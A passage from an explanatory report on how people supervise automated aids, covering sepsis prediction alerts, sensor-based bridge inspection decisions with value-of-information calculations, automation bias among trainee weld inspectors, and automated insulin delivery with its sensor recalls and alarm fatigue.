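In the example above, the alert had a lead of 3¾ hours but the doctor had a lead of four, so the alert came a quarter of an hour too late to warn her. The doctor's lead may often be long. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read case histories based on eight real patients. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that many models use as their training target.

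### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The first was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, including antibiotics. The second combines many decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

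The best evidence on the new version comes from three 2026 evaluations: Wong's, Dutta's, and a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

| Evaluation | Hospital stays or visits | Version of the model | AUC per stay | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026), four health systems | 227,091 | Locally trained | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
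| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | Locally trained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | General | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version clearly ranks patients better than the old one. When Wong's team ran both on the same patients, the old version reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The new version also depends less on doctors' actions. Its AUC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the team excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Among the patients with sepsis whom it flagged, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the hospital system.

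Dutta and colleagues agree only in part. They found that discarding scores recorded after culture or antibiotic orders made no difference under the Sepsis-3 definition, but discarding those recorded after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed and that the model's dependence on lactate orders does not explain the whole fall in AUC.

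The overall figure also includes many easy cases. In 68% of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom staff most need help, the AUC was 0.75.

These figures describe whole hospital stays, but a nurse sees one alert at a time. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, so about three to five of every 100 alerts would be followed by sepsis in that time. At Tufts, where Tuttle and colleagues looked eight hours ahead, the figure was about four in 100. The model's AUC for individual predictions there was only 0.62, compared with about 0.75 to 0.85 in the other two evaluations. Local training may explain part of the difference. Tuttle's team also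 compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the tendency of sepsis to occur soon after arrival could not raise the AUC.

Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making them more accurate. In Tuttle's analysis, muting lowered the AUC to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, and the mute then blocks the one that would have come at the right time. Control-room engineers face the same problem when a rule that suppresses nuisance alarms also hides a real one.

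The evaluations can misclassify alerts, and better ranking cannot fix this. Under Sepsis-3 as these studies applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert that correctly identifies a patient therefore counts as false if everyone then overlooks that patient. An alert may also count as correct because it prompted a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs were failing for another reason. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, so this second error is unlikely to have had a large effect.

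The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, and the evaluation excluded them. Staff have to recognise sepsis in these patients unaided. None of the three evaluations measured whether the alerts saved lives.

### Making someone responsible for the answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) so that a doctor has to respond to each alert. The doctor opens it, sees which findings triggered it, and either confirms that she suspects sepsis or dismisses the alert. Her response draws on facts that the record lacks, such as how the patient looks. The hospital can also see which alerts nobody has answered.

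Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, followed the system's use at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about 34 of every 100 alerts overall. This figure is higher than the 12 per 100 at Michigan, but the two measure different things. A confirmation records what a clinician believed when she saw the alert, and automation bias could lead her to confirm one that she should have dismissed.

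Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of about 19%) among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it estimates the benefit of a quick response, not the benefit of having the system. Some doctors would have treated the patient just as quickly without an alert. The quick responses were also not assigned at random. A doctor confirms quickly when the case is typical and she has time, and patients with typical cases on well-staffed wards may survive more often anyway. Patients with a confusing mixture of illnesses may get a slow response and die for reasons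 that faster antibiotics would not have changed. Statistical adjustment can account for recorded differences such as age and blood pressure, but not for how puzzling a patient seemed at the bedside.

Duke University's Sepsis Watch puts a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team between the model and the treating doctor. The nurse watches a list of high-risk patients in the emergency department, reviews their records and telephones the doctor about those who seem to need treatment. The doctor can ask the nurse questions and doesn't receive the alerts that the nurse has ruled out.

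Having a nurse screen the alerts could reduce the doctor's alert fatigue. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. If the nurse passes on 18 of those 20 and 20 of the 80 false alerts, the doctor gets 38 calls, and 47% of them are correct. But the doctor never hears about the other two patients with sepsis, and the nurse still has to review all 100 records. The benefit depends on whether the nurse can tell true alerts from false ones using a record the model has already analysed. Experiments can test whether experts add information to a score in this way.

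Nguyen and colleagues report that Sepsis Watch was associated with faster antibiotics and improvements in other steps of care, but required substantial infrastructure and organisation. Faster antibiotics do not guarantee fewer deaths. The review also describes a similar arrangement in five emergency departments, where nurse navigators and remote specialists followed up automated monitoring. Completion of the SEP-1 bundle there rose from 68.4% to 78.3%, but staff training or greater attention to sepsis could account for part of the rise because the study compared an earlier period with a later one.

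Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, ran one with the first Epic model in a Cleveland emergency department. About half of the 598 patients received usual care. For the others, the system flagged the record and notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Kamran and colleagues, by contrast, cite a study that found no such improvement with the same model. The pharmacist's involvement may explain the difference, because a pharmacist can prepare the drug and prompt the doctor. If so, even a poor model can speed up treatment when its alerts reach someone who can remove a delay, although this was a small trial at one hospital.

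The largest trial tested a much simpler rule. Arabi and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced alerts in random order across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. The rule used only three bedside signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness), so a nurse could apply it without a computer. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Because every ward had its alert period last, the result depends on how well the analysis allowed for other changes over time, including the pandemic. Still, it is stronger evidence that alerts can save lives than any of the AUC figures.

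## Inspecting structures and machines from sensor data

An engineer who receives a warning about a bridge can usually send someone to look at it, whereas no single test confirms sepsis. The visit costs money and may close a lane, and the inspector may still miss the damage. In experiments, trainee inspectors who checked a report from flaw-detecting software corrected some of its mistakes but added some of their own. Researchers have worked out a rule for when an inspection is worth its cost, but it relies on the software's estimate of the risk.

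### From a vibration or an echo to a repair

Structural health monitoring runs all year, using a few sensors fixed to a structure, such as a bridge, an aircraft wing or a wind turbine, and software that searches their readings for signs of damage. In non-destructive testing, an inspector examines one part closely on one day, using a probe to look for flaws without cutting the part open.

Traffic and wind make a bridge vibrate, and sensors on the deck record the movement. Software then works out the bridge's natural frequencies, the rates at which it vibrates most readily. In the simplest model, a weight on a spring, the formula is:

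natural frequency = (1 ÷ 2π) × √(stiffness ÷ mass)

Cracks make a bridge less stiff, so its natural frequencies fall. Frequency is therefore a damage indicator, a number that tends to change when damage occurs. An engineer or a program uses the indicator to make a diagnosis (what is wrong, and where) and then a maintenance decision, such as repairing the bridge, limiting traffic or doing nothing.

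In this model, a 5% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by about 2.5%. A new layer of asphalt that adds 5% to the mass lowers it by about 2.4%. The sensors cannot tell the two apart, but an engineer who knows that a crew resurfaced the bridge last week would suspect the asphalt first. Other facts can change a diagnosis in the same way:

| What the engineer knows | What the sensors show | How it changes the diagnosis |
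|---|---|---|
| An overloaded lorry crossed last night | A small, lasting drop in frequency | Makes real damage more likely |
| A crew has just resurfaced the deck | The same drop | Makes damage less likely |
| It is far below freezing | Normal or raised frequencies | The cold may be hiding damage |
| One sensor has worked loose | Odd readings from one place | Points to the sensor, not the bridge |

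Engineers follow the same steps with machines. Powrie (2025), in *People benefit from medicine, but machines need healthcare too*, describes how they watch temperature, pressure or vibration for a steady trend or a crossed threshold, then link several abnormal readings to a probable cause. If the cause remains unclear, a technician may look inside the machine with a borescope, a camera on a long flexible cable. Poor light often makes the pictures hard to interpret, but Powrie considers these inspections vital because they show which physical condition goes with which readings.

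In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends a pulse of sound into the metal, and a flaw reflects part of it. Sound travels through steel at roughly 5,900 metres a second, so an echo that returns after ten millionths of a second comes from about 3 cm down. In eddy-current testing, a coil creates small loops of current in the metal, and a crack disturbs them. Both methods produce "indications", signals that may come from a flaw or from something harmless, such as a screw hole. The inspector has to decide which indications are flaws and measure the size of those flaws, which largely determines whether the part is safe to use.

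The Z24, a concrete highway bridge in Switzerland, shows how much weather can affect sensor data. Researchers monitored it for a year before its demolition and deliberately damaged it in stages towards the end of that period. They obtained 3,932 sets of its first four natural frequencies, with the damage beginning at set 3,476. Long before then, the frequencies had shifted during a spell of severe cold, probably because the asphalt had stiffened. Stiffening raises the frequencies and damage lowers them, so severe cold could hide the effect of a crack.

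Instruments on the bridge also recorded the air and deck temperatures. Hughes, Bull and colleagues later tested software on these data in *On risk-based active learning for structural health monitoring* (2021), but the software used only the frequencies. An engineer who checked the temperature before trusting the software's diagnosis would have been exercising contextual judgement.

### Trainee inspectors checking an automated aid

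Inspectors must stay alert through tedious, repetitive work, as *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* points out, even though most of the parts they test contain no flaws. This is one reason to have software list possible flaws and a person check the list. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied this arrangement for the welds of canisters meant to hold spent nuclear fuel, to find out what happens when the software is wrong. When specialists assessed how such inspections could fail, they rated eddy-current testing as less risky than other methods because they trusted the software that helps evaluate its data.

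Bertović recruited 70 trainees in non-destructive testing, who understood the field but had never evaluated such data, and analysed the results of 68. After half an hour's training, each received seven images of welds containing 36 indications of real flaws, along with a report that listed them with their measurements. She had prepared the report herself and put in seven errors, but the trainees believed that an automated aid had written it.

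| Error in the report | Number | Average number the trainees accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw missing from the list | 3 | 1.75 |
| Flaw given the wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| Harmless signal listed as a flaw | 2 | 1.07 |

On average, the trainees accepted 3.79 of the seven errors (54%), and every trainee accepted at least one. They were supposed to zoom in on and measure each of the 36 indications. Screen recordings of 44 trainees show that 57% zoomed in on all of them and only 39% measured them all. Those who overlooked two or three of the missing flaws had checked fewer indications than the rest, partly because a trainee who noticed a missing flaw would normally zoom in on it and measure it, which raised her count. But the incomplete checks are a sign of complacency, whatever caused the individual errors. They also suggest a different problem from the one in Chen's mammography experiment, where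 readers looked at the cancers the software had missed almost as often as they did without the software.

Half the trainees had read that the aid was almost always correct and half that it was not always correct, but the two groups did not detectably differ in how they later rated its performance. Their own experience with the aid seems to have mattered more. Trainees who spotted their first error among the first seven indications accepted an average of 2.86 of the seven errors, compared with 4.12 for those who spotted one later. Careful people probably spot errors sooner, so this doesn't prove that spotting an error early makes people more careful. Bertović still recommends including failures of the aid in training, which fits other experiments she cites. Her experiment may understate how readily people accept the aid's errors, because everyone's first two images included an error.

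About 71% of the trainees also replaced at least one correct size in the report with a wrong one. Their corrections raised the share of flaws found from 91% to 94% but lowered the share of correct sizes from 94% to 86%. This amounts to about one more flaw found and almost three more wrong sizes per trainee. Whether the checks were worthwhile depends on whether the new sizes moved any flaw across the limit for a repair.

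Distrust of the aid may have had little to do with the wrong sizes. The trainees measured a flaw by counting pixels, including those that touched its side but not those that touched it only at a corner. Bertović suspects that some misunderstood this rule or typed a value into the wrong spreadsheet. A larger weakness is that nobody worked without the aid, which was also true of Dratsch's mammography experiment, so the three missing flaws may simply have been hard to see.

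Bertović ran a similar experiment in which the report supposedly came from a colleague. The 55 participants, mostly trainees, checked ultrasound results for 37 indications, and half were told that the colleague had years of experience. Bertović expected this group to check less carefully, but they did no worse than the others. Both groups' results had fewer missed flaws and false alarms than the report, but just as many wrong sizes. The colleague's work was visibly poor, and Bertović thinks the participants made up for it with extra effort. Like the experiment with the aid, this one gives little evidence of how people check a partner who is nearly always right.

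Bertović had meant to put nine errors into the colleague's report, but it contained 13. The flaw sizes she treated as true came from the company that had inspected the part, and some differed when she later measured the flaws with an algorithm. As she notes, the only way to know exactly which flaws a part contains is to cut it up. Researchers who test inspectors, and engineers who train software on inspectors' findings, therefore often have to treat an earlier inspection as correct.

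*Visual testing*, a study of people who inspect parts by eye, found that years in the job had no decisive effect on how many flaws they detected. Experience with the particular component seemed to help, and practical training can provide that. An inspector who knows what a sound example of a particular type of weld looks like has a better basis for rejecting a machine's finding about one than an inspector who has spent the same number of years on other parts.

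### When an inspection is worth its cost

Monitoring software needs examples of damage to learn from, but these are scarce for structures such as bridges, which are rarely damaged deliberately for testing. Active learning collects examples gradually. The software starts with a few readings for which an engineer has already established the structure's condition, and requests an inspection when knowing the condition behind a new reading would be especially useful. That reading and the engineer's finding become another training example.

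Earlier monitoring software requested an inspection when its estimate of the structure's or machine's condition was most uncertain, or when a reading looked unlike anything in its training data. Hughes and colleagues proposed requesting one only when the result could improve the maintenance decision by more than the inspection costs. This is a form of deferral, which researchers have also tried in medical AI.

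The rule uses a quantity called the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn the true condition before acting:

EVPI = Σ [P(condition) × best value(condition)] − best of Σ [P(condition) × value(condition, action)]

The first term is the average result if someone learns the condition and then picks the best action for it. The second is the average result of the single action that looks best when the condition is unknown. The software requests an inspection if the EVPI exceeds the cost of inspecting.

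Suppose a bridge has a 5% chance of damage. Unrepaired damage costs 1,000, and a repair costs 30 and always works. Without an inspection, doing nothing costs 50 on average (5% of 1,000), so the owner should repair the bridge for 30. If she could first learn whether the bridge was damaged, she would repair it only when needed, at an average cost of 1.5 (5% of 30). The information is therefore worth 30 − 1.5 = 28.5. If the chance of damage is only 0.1%, doing nothing is better than repairing, at an average cost of 1. Knowing the bridge's condition would reduce this to 0.03, so the information is worth 0.97. An inspection that costs 10 is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

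| Chance of damage | Best action without inspection | Average cost without inspection | Average cost if the truth is known | Value of information | Inspect for 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | No |
| 5% | Repair | 30 | 1.5 | 28.5 | Yes |
| 50% | Repair | 30 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| 80% | Repair | 30 | 24 | 6 | No |

With these costs, an inspection is worth its cost when the chance of damage is between about 1% and 67%. Below that range the owner should do nothing, and above it she should repair the bridge without inspecting it. The information is worth most at 3%, where repairing and doing nothing cost the same. Under a rule based on uncertainty alone, an inspection would be worth most at 50%, where damage is as likely as not, but the owner should repair the bridge at that point even if she has no inspection result.

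The rule can give results that an engineer would find hard to accept. In a worked example by Hughes and colleagues, the software gives a structure a 40% chance of being sound, 30% of minor damage, 20% of significant damage and 10% of having failed already. Maintenance costs 30, and being in the failed state costs 75. The information from an inspection is worth 5.4, but the inspection costs 7, so the rule is against inspecting. The information is worth less than it costs because it would change the decision only if the structure had failed. In the other three conditions, doing nothing is the best choice. This result depends on the example's costs, which Hughes and colleagues chose for illustration. If a collapse could kill someone, the owner would have to set the cost of failure far higher.

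Whoever sets these costs therefore controls when a person becomes involved. In the bridge example, at a 5% chance of damage, reducing the loss from 1,000 to 200 lowers the value of information from 28.5 to 8.5, so the inspection no longer takes place. Hughes and colleagues saw a similar effect with the Z24 data. When they halved the loss for advanced damage, the method left the bridge alone, without an inspection, over a wider range of readings.

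The inspector only reports the condition, and the method then picks the maintenance action with the best expected result. If she knows that the owner plans to replace the bridge next spring, her knowledge affects the decision only if someone changes the costs the method uses.

Hughes and colleagues compared their rule with inspections at random times, on simulated data and on the Z24 records, repeating each test 1,000 times. Maintenance decisions improved faster with the rule. No inspector took part, because the researchers already had a label for every reading and revealed it when the software selected that reading for inspection. Some of those labels were assumptions. For example, the researchers called the first half of the readings from the damaged bridge "incipient" damage and the second half "advanced". They also scored an unnecessary repair and a missed case of damage as equally bad,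 which they acknowledge is unrealistic for many structures.

### If the inspector or the estimate is wrong

The calculation assumes that the inspector is always right, which Bertović's results make doubtful. Suppose the inspector in the bridge example detects only 80% of damage and never raises a false alarm. At a 5% chance of damage, her visit is worth 18.8 instead of 28.5, still more than its cost of 10. If she detects only 60%, the visit is worth 9.1, which is less than it costs. An owner who used the standard formula would still send her and might rely too much on her finding that the bridge was sound.

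A missed crack also does lasting harm, because the software then learns from data on a damaged bridge labelled "undamaged". *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (Hughes, Bull and colleagues, 2022) notes that engineers can replace the assumption of perfect inspection with a model of how often inspectors err. That model would need measured error rates, ideally for the same type of component. Engineers could also keep the software's diagnosis from the inspector until she has recorded her own. Bertović similarly advises that human checkers should not know what the first inspector found.

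The formula also requires calibrated probabilities. When the software gives a 5% chance of damage, about 5% of such bridges should be damaged. If it gives 0.1% when the true chance is 5%, nobody inspects or repairs the bridge, and the expected loss is 50. Inspecting the bridge and making any necessary repair would have cost 11.5 on average.

The opposite error is cheaper. If the software gives 5% when the true chance is 0.1%, the owner pays 10 for an unnecessary visit, and the inspector's finding helps to correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low prevents the inspection that would correct it. The engineer sees no request and, like an operator whose alarm system has suppressed an alarm, cannot tell whether all is well. This is a danger early on, when the software has few examples. In the Z24 test, Hughes and colleagues concluded that decisions based on the initial model would have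 been over-confident, because the model after training requested inspections where the initial model had not.

More inspections don't always improve the estimates. The rule concentrates inspections on readings where the decision is close, so the training examples gradually stop resembling the bridge's ordinary behaviour. In the 2021 simulated test, decisions began to get slightly worse after 28 inspections. Hughes and colleagues tried two remedies in 2022. One lets the software learn from uninspected readings as well, and its success depended on how well the model's assumptions fitted the data. The other, which was much more robust, uses a model that learns only the boundaries between conditions, without describing the full spread of readings in each. A careful choice of model also reduced the number of inspections.

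*Active learning for regression in engineering populations* (2024) points out that a system working on live data loses the chance to get a label for a reading if it doesn't request one at the time. A bridge's owner can't fill that gap later, because an inspector who visits in May can't establish for certain what condition the bridge was in when the sensors took a reading in March.

The third assumption is that the software has a complete list of possible conditions. Hughes and colleagues need this list in advance because the formula requires a cost for each condition. For the Z24 bridge, they could include "undamaged but cold" as a separate condition because they already had the whole year's readings. Suppose instead that a river washes away the soil around a pier, and the list contains only cracks and cold weather. The software still has to divide 100% of the probability among the listed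 conditions. If the readings look most like cold weather, it may give that condition nearly all the probability, and the calculated value of an inspection falls almost to zero.

The older rule, which triggers an inspection when a reading looks unlike anything in the training data, might catch this case. An owner could use both rules and also keep some inspections on a fixed schedule, regardless of the software's estimates. By the formula, most of those scheduled visits would cost more than they are worth, but the formula cannot account for the value of finding a kind of damage that nobody listed. A scheduled inspector may notice the missing soil.

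## Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin delivery system changes the dose of a powerful drug every few minutes, day and night, without anyone's approval, whereas the owner of a bridge usually has days to decide what to do about a warning. The person supervising the system is usually the patient or a parent, who has other things to do and sleeps for a third of the time. Trials show that these systems control glucose better than other treatments do. But they act on a single sensor, as a flight control system on the Boeing 737 MAX did, and the patient has to notice when that sensor is wrong.

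### From a sensor under the skin to a dose

Insulin lets the body's tissues take up glucose from the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none, so they inject it or wear a pump that delivers it under the skin. With too little insulin, blood glucose rises, which can cause a dangerous build-up of acids within hours or days and damages nerves and blood vessels over years. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can quickly leave the patient confused or unconscious. Patients usually aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

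The data come from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the arm or abdomen that estimates glucose every one to five minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid around the cells, so its readings can lag a finger-prick blood test by up to 15 minutes, according to WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026). If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a 15-minute delay makes the reading 30 mg/dL too high, even though the sensor is working normally.

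An algorithm then predicts future glucose levels. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* describes one that predicts them 30 minutes ahead. The pump reduces or stops insulin if the algorithm predicts low glucose, and delivers more, sometimes as an extra correction dose, if it predicts high glucose. Tandem's system repeats this process every five minutes. All four stages are therefore automated, and the user can veto the system's actions only by switching to manual mode or stopping the pump.

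Automated insulin delivery reacts too slowly to handle meals by itself. Juice can raise glucose within minutes, but the sensor shows the rise late, and the insulin that the pump then delivers takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. A very large dose might catch up, but the pump cannot remove insulin once it is delivered, so glucose could drop sharply afterwards. In a hybrid closed-loop system, the usual kind, the user therefore enters the carbohydrate in each meal before eating, and the pump gives a dose for it. The user also announces exercise, which can lower glucose while earlier insulin is still working. The sensor cannot detect a meal or a run before it starts, so the system depends on the user's contextual judgement several times a day.

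### Time in range, and how close full automation is

Two recent randomised trials tested Tandem's algorithm. Tandem Diabetes Care, which sells the system, summarises both in an announcement of the system's approval in Canada. The CIRCUIT trial, published in 2025, compared it with usual treatment (injections or a pump, plus a continuous glucose monitor) in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes. Women using the automated system spent an extra 12.6% of the day, about three hours, in the stricter target range for pregnancy (63 to 140 mg/dL).

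The other trial, 2IQP, enrolled more than 300 people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin. Its main measure was A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. A1C is useful evidence because, unlike time in range, it does not rely on the sensor's readings. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with the automated system and by 0.3 points with the patients' existing insulin treatment. Both groups wore the same type of sensor, so the sensor doesn't explain the difference. Some of the gain may still have come from having a pump at all, because the control group continued their previous treatment.

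*Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues, 2026), a position statement for the European and American diabetes associations, describes automated insulin delivery as the best available technology for regulating glucose. Automated delivery also reduces distress about diabetes in adults and children compared with usual care, without raising the risk of adverse events.

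A fully automatic system would not need users to announce meals or exercise. Some experimental designs add glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so the system can reverse a fall as well as a rise. Bruttomesso and colleagues cite a short randomised trial of such a system in people whose pancreas had been removed. It controlled glucose better than pump or pen treatment, with no information about meals or exercise, but they want larger trials before judging its long-term safety.

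Most patients still use hybrid systems. A tubeless version of Tandem's pump, which the company plans to launch in the United States in 2027, is also hybrid. Its automatic correction dose can reduce the effect of a forgotten meal, but only after the algorithm has predicted high glucose. Current systems work best when patients count carbohydrates, although Bruttomesso and colleagues report that rough estimates can give adequate control.

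### A child who sleeps on his sensor

Pressure on a glucose sensor can cause a false low reading, which doctors call a compression low. When the wearer lies on the sensor, the glucose concentration in the fluid around its tip falls, while blood glucose does not.

Suppose a boy's pump normally delivers 0.6 units of insulin an hour overnight, and each unit lowers his glucose by 60 mg/dL. At 2 am he rolls onto the arm with the sensor.

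| Time | Sensor reading (mg/dL) | True glucose (mg/dL) | What the pump does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 130 | 130 | Delivers the usual dose |
| 2.20 | 65 | 130 | Stops insulin and sounds a low alarm |
| 3.20 | 140, after he rolls off the sensor | 140 | Resumes insulin |
| 5.00 | 160 | 160 | Delivers extra insulin to bring glucose down |

The rise is delayed because insulin delivered before 2.20 keeps working for a few hours. He misses 0.6 units of insulin during the hour's pause, enough to leave his glucose about 36 mg/dL higher than it would have been, which is a nuisance but not an emergency.

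A parent who hears the alarm can make the rise much worse. If she gives the boy juice containing 15 grams of carbohydrate, his glucose might rise by a further 60 mg/dL, to more than 220. Her response, like the pump's, would be reasonable if the reading were correct. But she can see how he is lying, which is information the algorithm lacks. A finger-prick test would show 130, and moving him off his arm would correct the sensor reading.

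Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, describes this pattern in one 10-year-old boy with a hybrid system. Over 14 days, his caregivers had to intervene on 12 nights, for one to two hours at a time. They gave 18 manual correction doses and made more than 85 other entries. After a correction, they often watched him for another 90 to 120 minutes, because the manual dose and the pump's resumed doses could together push his glucose too low.

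This is a single case from a period that Altnickel selected, and there is no comparable record from before the boy had the system. He had 14 readings below 70 mg/dL, but the figures don't separate the false lows from the real ones. His highest reading, 419 mg/dL, probably had another cause too, since a pause of an hour or two would not normally raise glucose so far. Altnickel reports that the boy's overall control improved with the system. The case shows how a parent can lose a night's sleep to a sensor error, but not how often this happens to other families.

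### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

Unlike a compression low, which ends when the sleeper moves, a manufacturing fault can last as long as the sensor, which may be two weeks. Abbott (2025) announced in November that it had found in tests that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings below the true level. The company traced the fault to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line were in the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half had already expired or been used.

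The US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of 7 January 2026. The agency's latest listed update, on 4 February, put the recall in its most serious class. An association does not prove that the sensor caused the injury. Dividing 860 by 3 million also does not give the risk per sensor, because Abbott's earlier count of 736 events was worldwide. Only 57 of those events, and none of the seven deaths in that count, occurred in the United States.

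According to the FDA, a false low reading can harm users by leading them to eat too much carbohydrate, or to skip or delay a dose of insulin. One lawsuit alleges that this kind of harm happened to Michael Ford, a 68-year-old Californian. Patient Safety Learning's *USA* (2026) reports that his son gave him fast-acting carbohydrate after a low alert. Paramedics later measured his glucose at 551 mg/dL, according to Newswav's *Patients alarmed after glucose monitors used by diabetics are recalled*, and he died the next day. Abbott's count does not include his death, and no court has yet established what his true glucose was when the alert sounded. If the lawsuit is right, a finger-prick test before he was given the carbohydrate could have exposed the error.

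An automated pump can do harm with the same sensor even if the user makes no decision. Suppose the sensor always reads 60 mg/dL too low and the algorithm targets 110. The pump will give less insulin until the reading settles near 110, which leaves true glucose near 170. The screen then shows good control, and no alarm sounds. This is a version of Bainbridge's hidden fault, except that the loop hides an error in its own sensor. Someone who doses by hand would at least see repeated low readings and might wonder why she felt well.

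The FDA gives no separate figure for people whose pumps dosed automatically, so its count of 860 injuries can't be used to tell whether automatic or manual dosing did more harm. Another recall directly concerned automatic dosing. A software defect caused two Tandem pumps to miscalculate the glucose trend if the sensor lost its connection while readings were above 255 mg/dL. According to the FDA record, the pumps could then deliver too much or too little insulin, even if the user had not misread anything.

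Falsely high readings are more dangerous in the short term. In September 2024, the FDA announced a recall of some Libre 3 sensors that read falsely high, with two reported injuries (American College of Physicians [ACP], 2024). If the boy's true glucose were 100 but his sensor read 250, a full correction to 110 would take 2.3 units of insulin, enough to lower his glucose by 140. Even half that dose would bring him down to about 30, which is life-threatening. A falsely low reading makes the pump withhold insulin, which usually leaves more time to notice the error.

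### When the pump stops and waits

In November 2026, the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that could wrongly detect a blockage in the flow of insulin. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October. When the pump detects a blockage, it stops delivering insulin and sounds an alarm. It starts again only after the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment.

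Stopping the pump makes sense when the tube is really blocked, because the insulin isn't getting through anyway and someone has to clear or replace the tube. When the pump detects a blockage that isn't there, requiring a person's approval to restart it creates the danger. If the user sleeps through the alarm or has learned to ignore it, her insulin stays off, so the harm from this faulty safety check depends partly on how quickly a tired person responds.

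### What users do with the alarms

Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes at one American health system for *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*. They compared people with automated pumps, people with a monitor and a pump they mostly controlled themselves, and people with a monitor alone.

| Reported by users | Automated pump (515) | Manual pump and monitor (79) | Monitor only (244) |
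|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms several times a day | 49% | 35% | 32% |
| Alarms often or always disruptive | 32% | 30% | 21% |
| Often or always ignore alarms | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| Often or always overcorrect lows | 34% | 33% | 26% |
| Alarms often or always helpful | 60% | 58% | 54% |

After adjustment for age, gender and years with diabetes, automated-pump users had 1.86 times the odds of ignoring alarms more often, compared with people who had only a monitor (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 2.47). Too few people used manual pumps to show clearly how much of the difference comes from automation and how much from wearing a pump.

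Several alarms a day would be few in an industrial control room, but operators there answer them as part of their job and go home after the shift. Automated insulin delivery adds its own alarms, for example when the algorithm cannot work out a safe dose or the pump changes mode. The same glucose reading may also set off alarms on the pump, a phone and a watch, and the user has to dismiss each one. Combining these into a single alarm would reduce the burden without hiding any information.

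A user may reasonably ignore a high-glucose alarm because she knows the pump is already giving more insulin, and Everett and colleagues did not ask which ignored alarms had needed a response. Overcorrection is more clearly a problem, because a user who eats as much as she would have without automation may send her glucose too high if the pump has already cut the insulin. The survey cannot establish that automation causes either habit. Only 18% of the people invited responded, their answers relied on memory, and people whose glucose is hard to control may be more likely to choose an automated pump.

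Other surveys suggest that parents become less responsive too. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on children, cites a survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted not responding when alarms sounded repeatedly. In another study, half of the people who had given up their monitors blamed too many alarms.

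Doctors disagree about where to set low-glucose alarms. Some recommend a very low threshold to avoid false alarms, while others recommend a higher one, which gives earlier warning but triggers more alarms. Waiting for several consecutive readings below the threshold can prevent brief false alarms, but it would not prevent most of those caused by compression lows, because a child can lie on a sensor for an hour.

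### Safeguards for a supervisor who may be asleep

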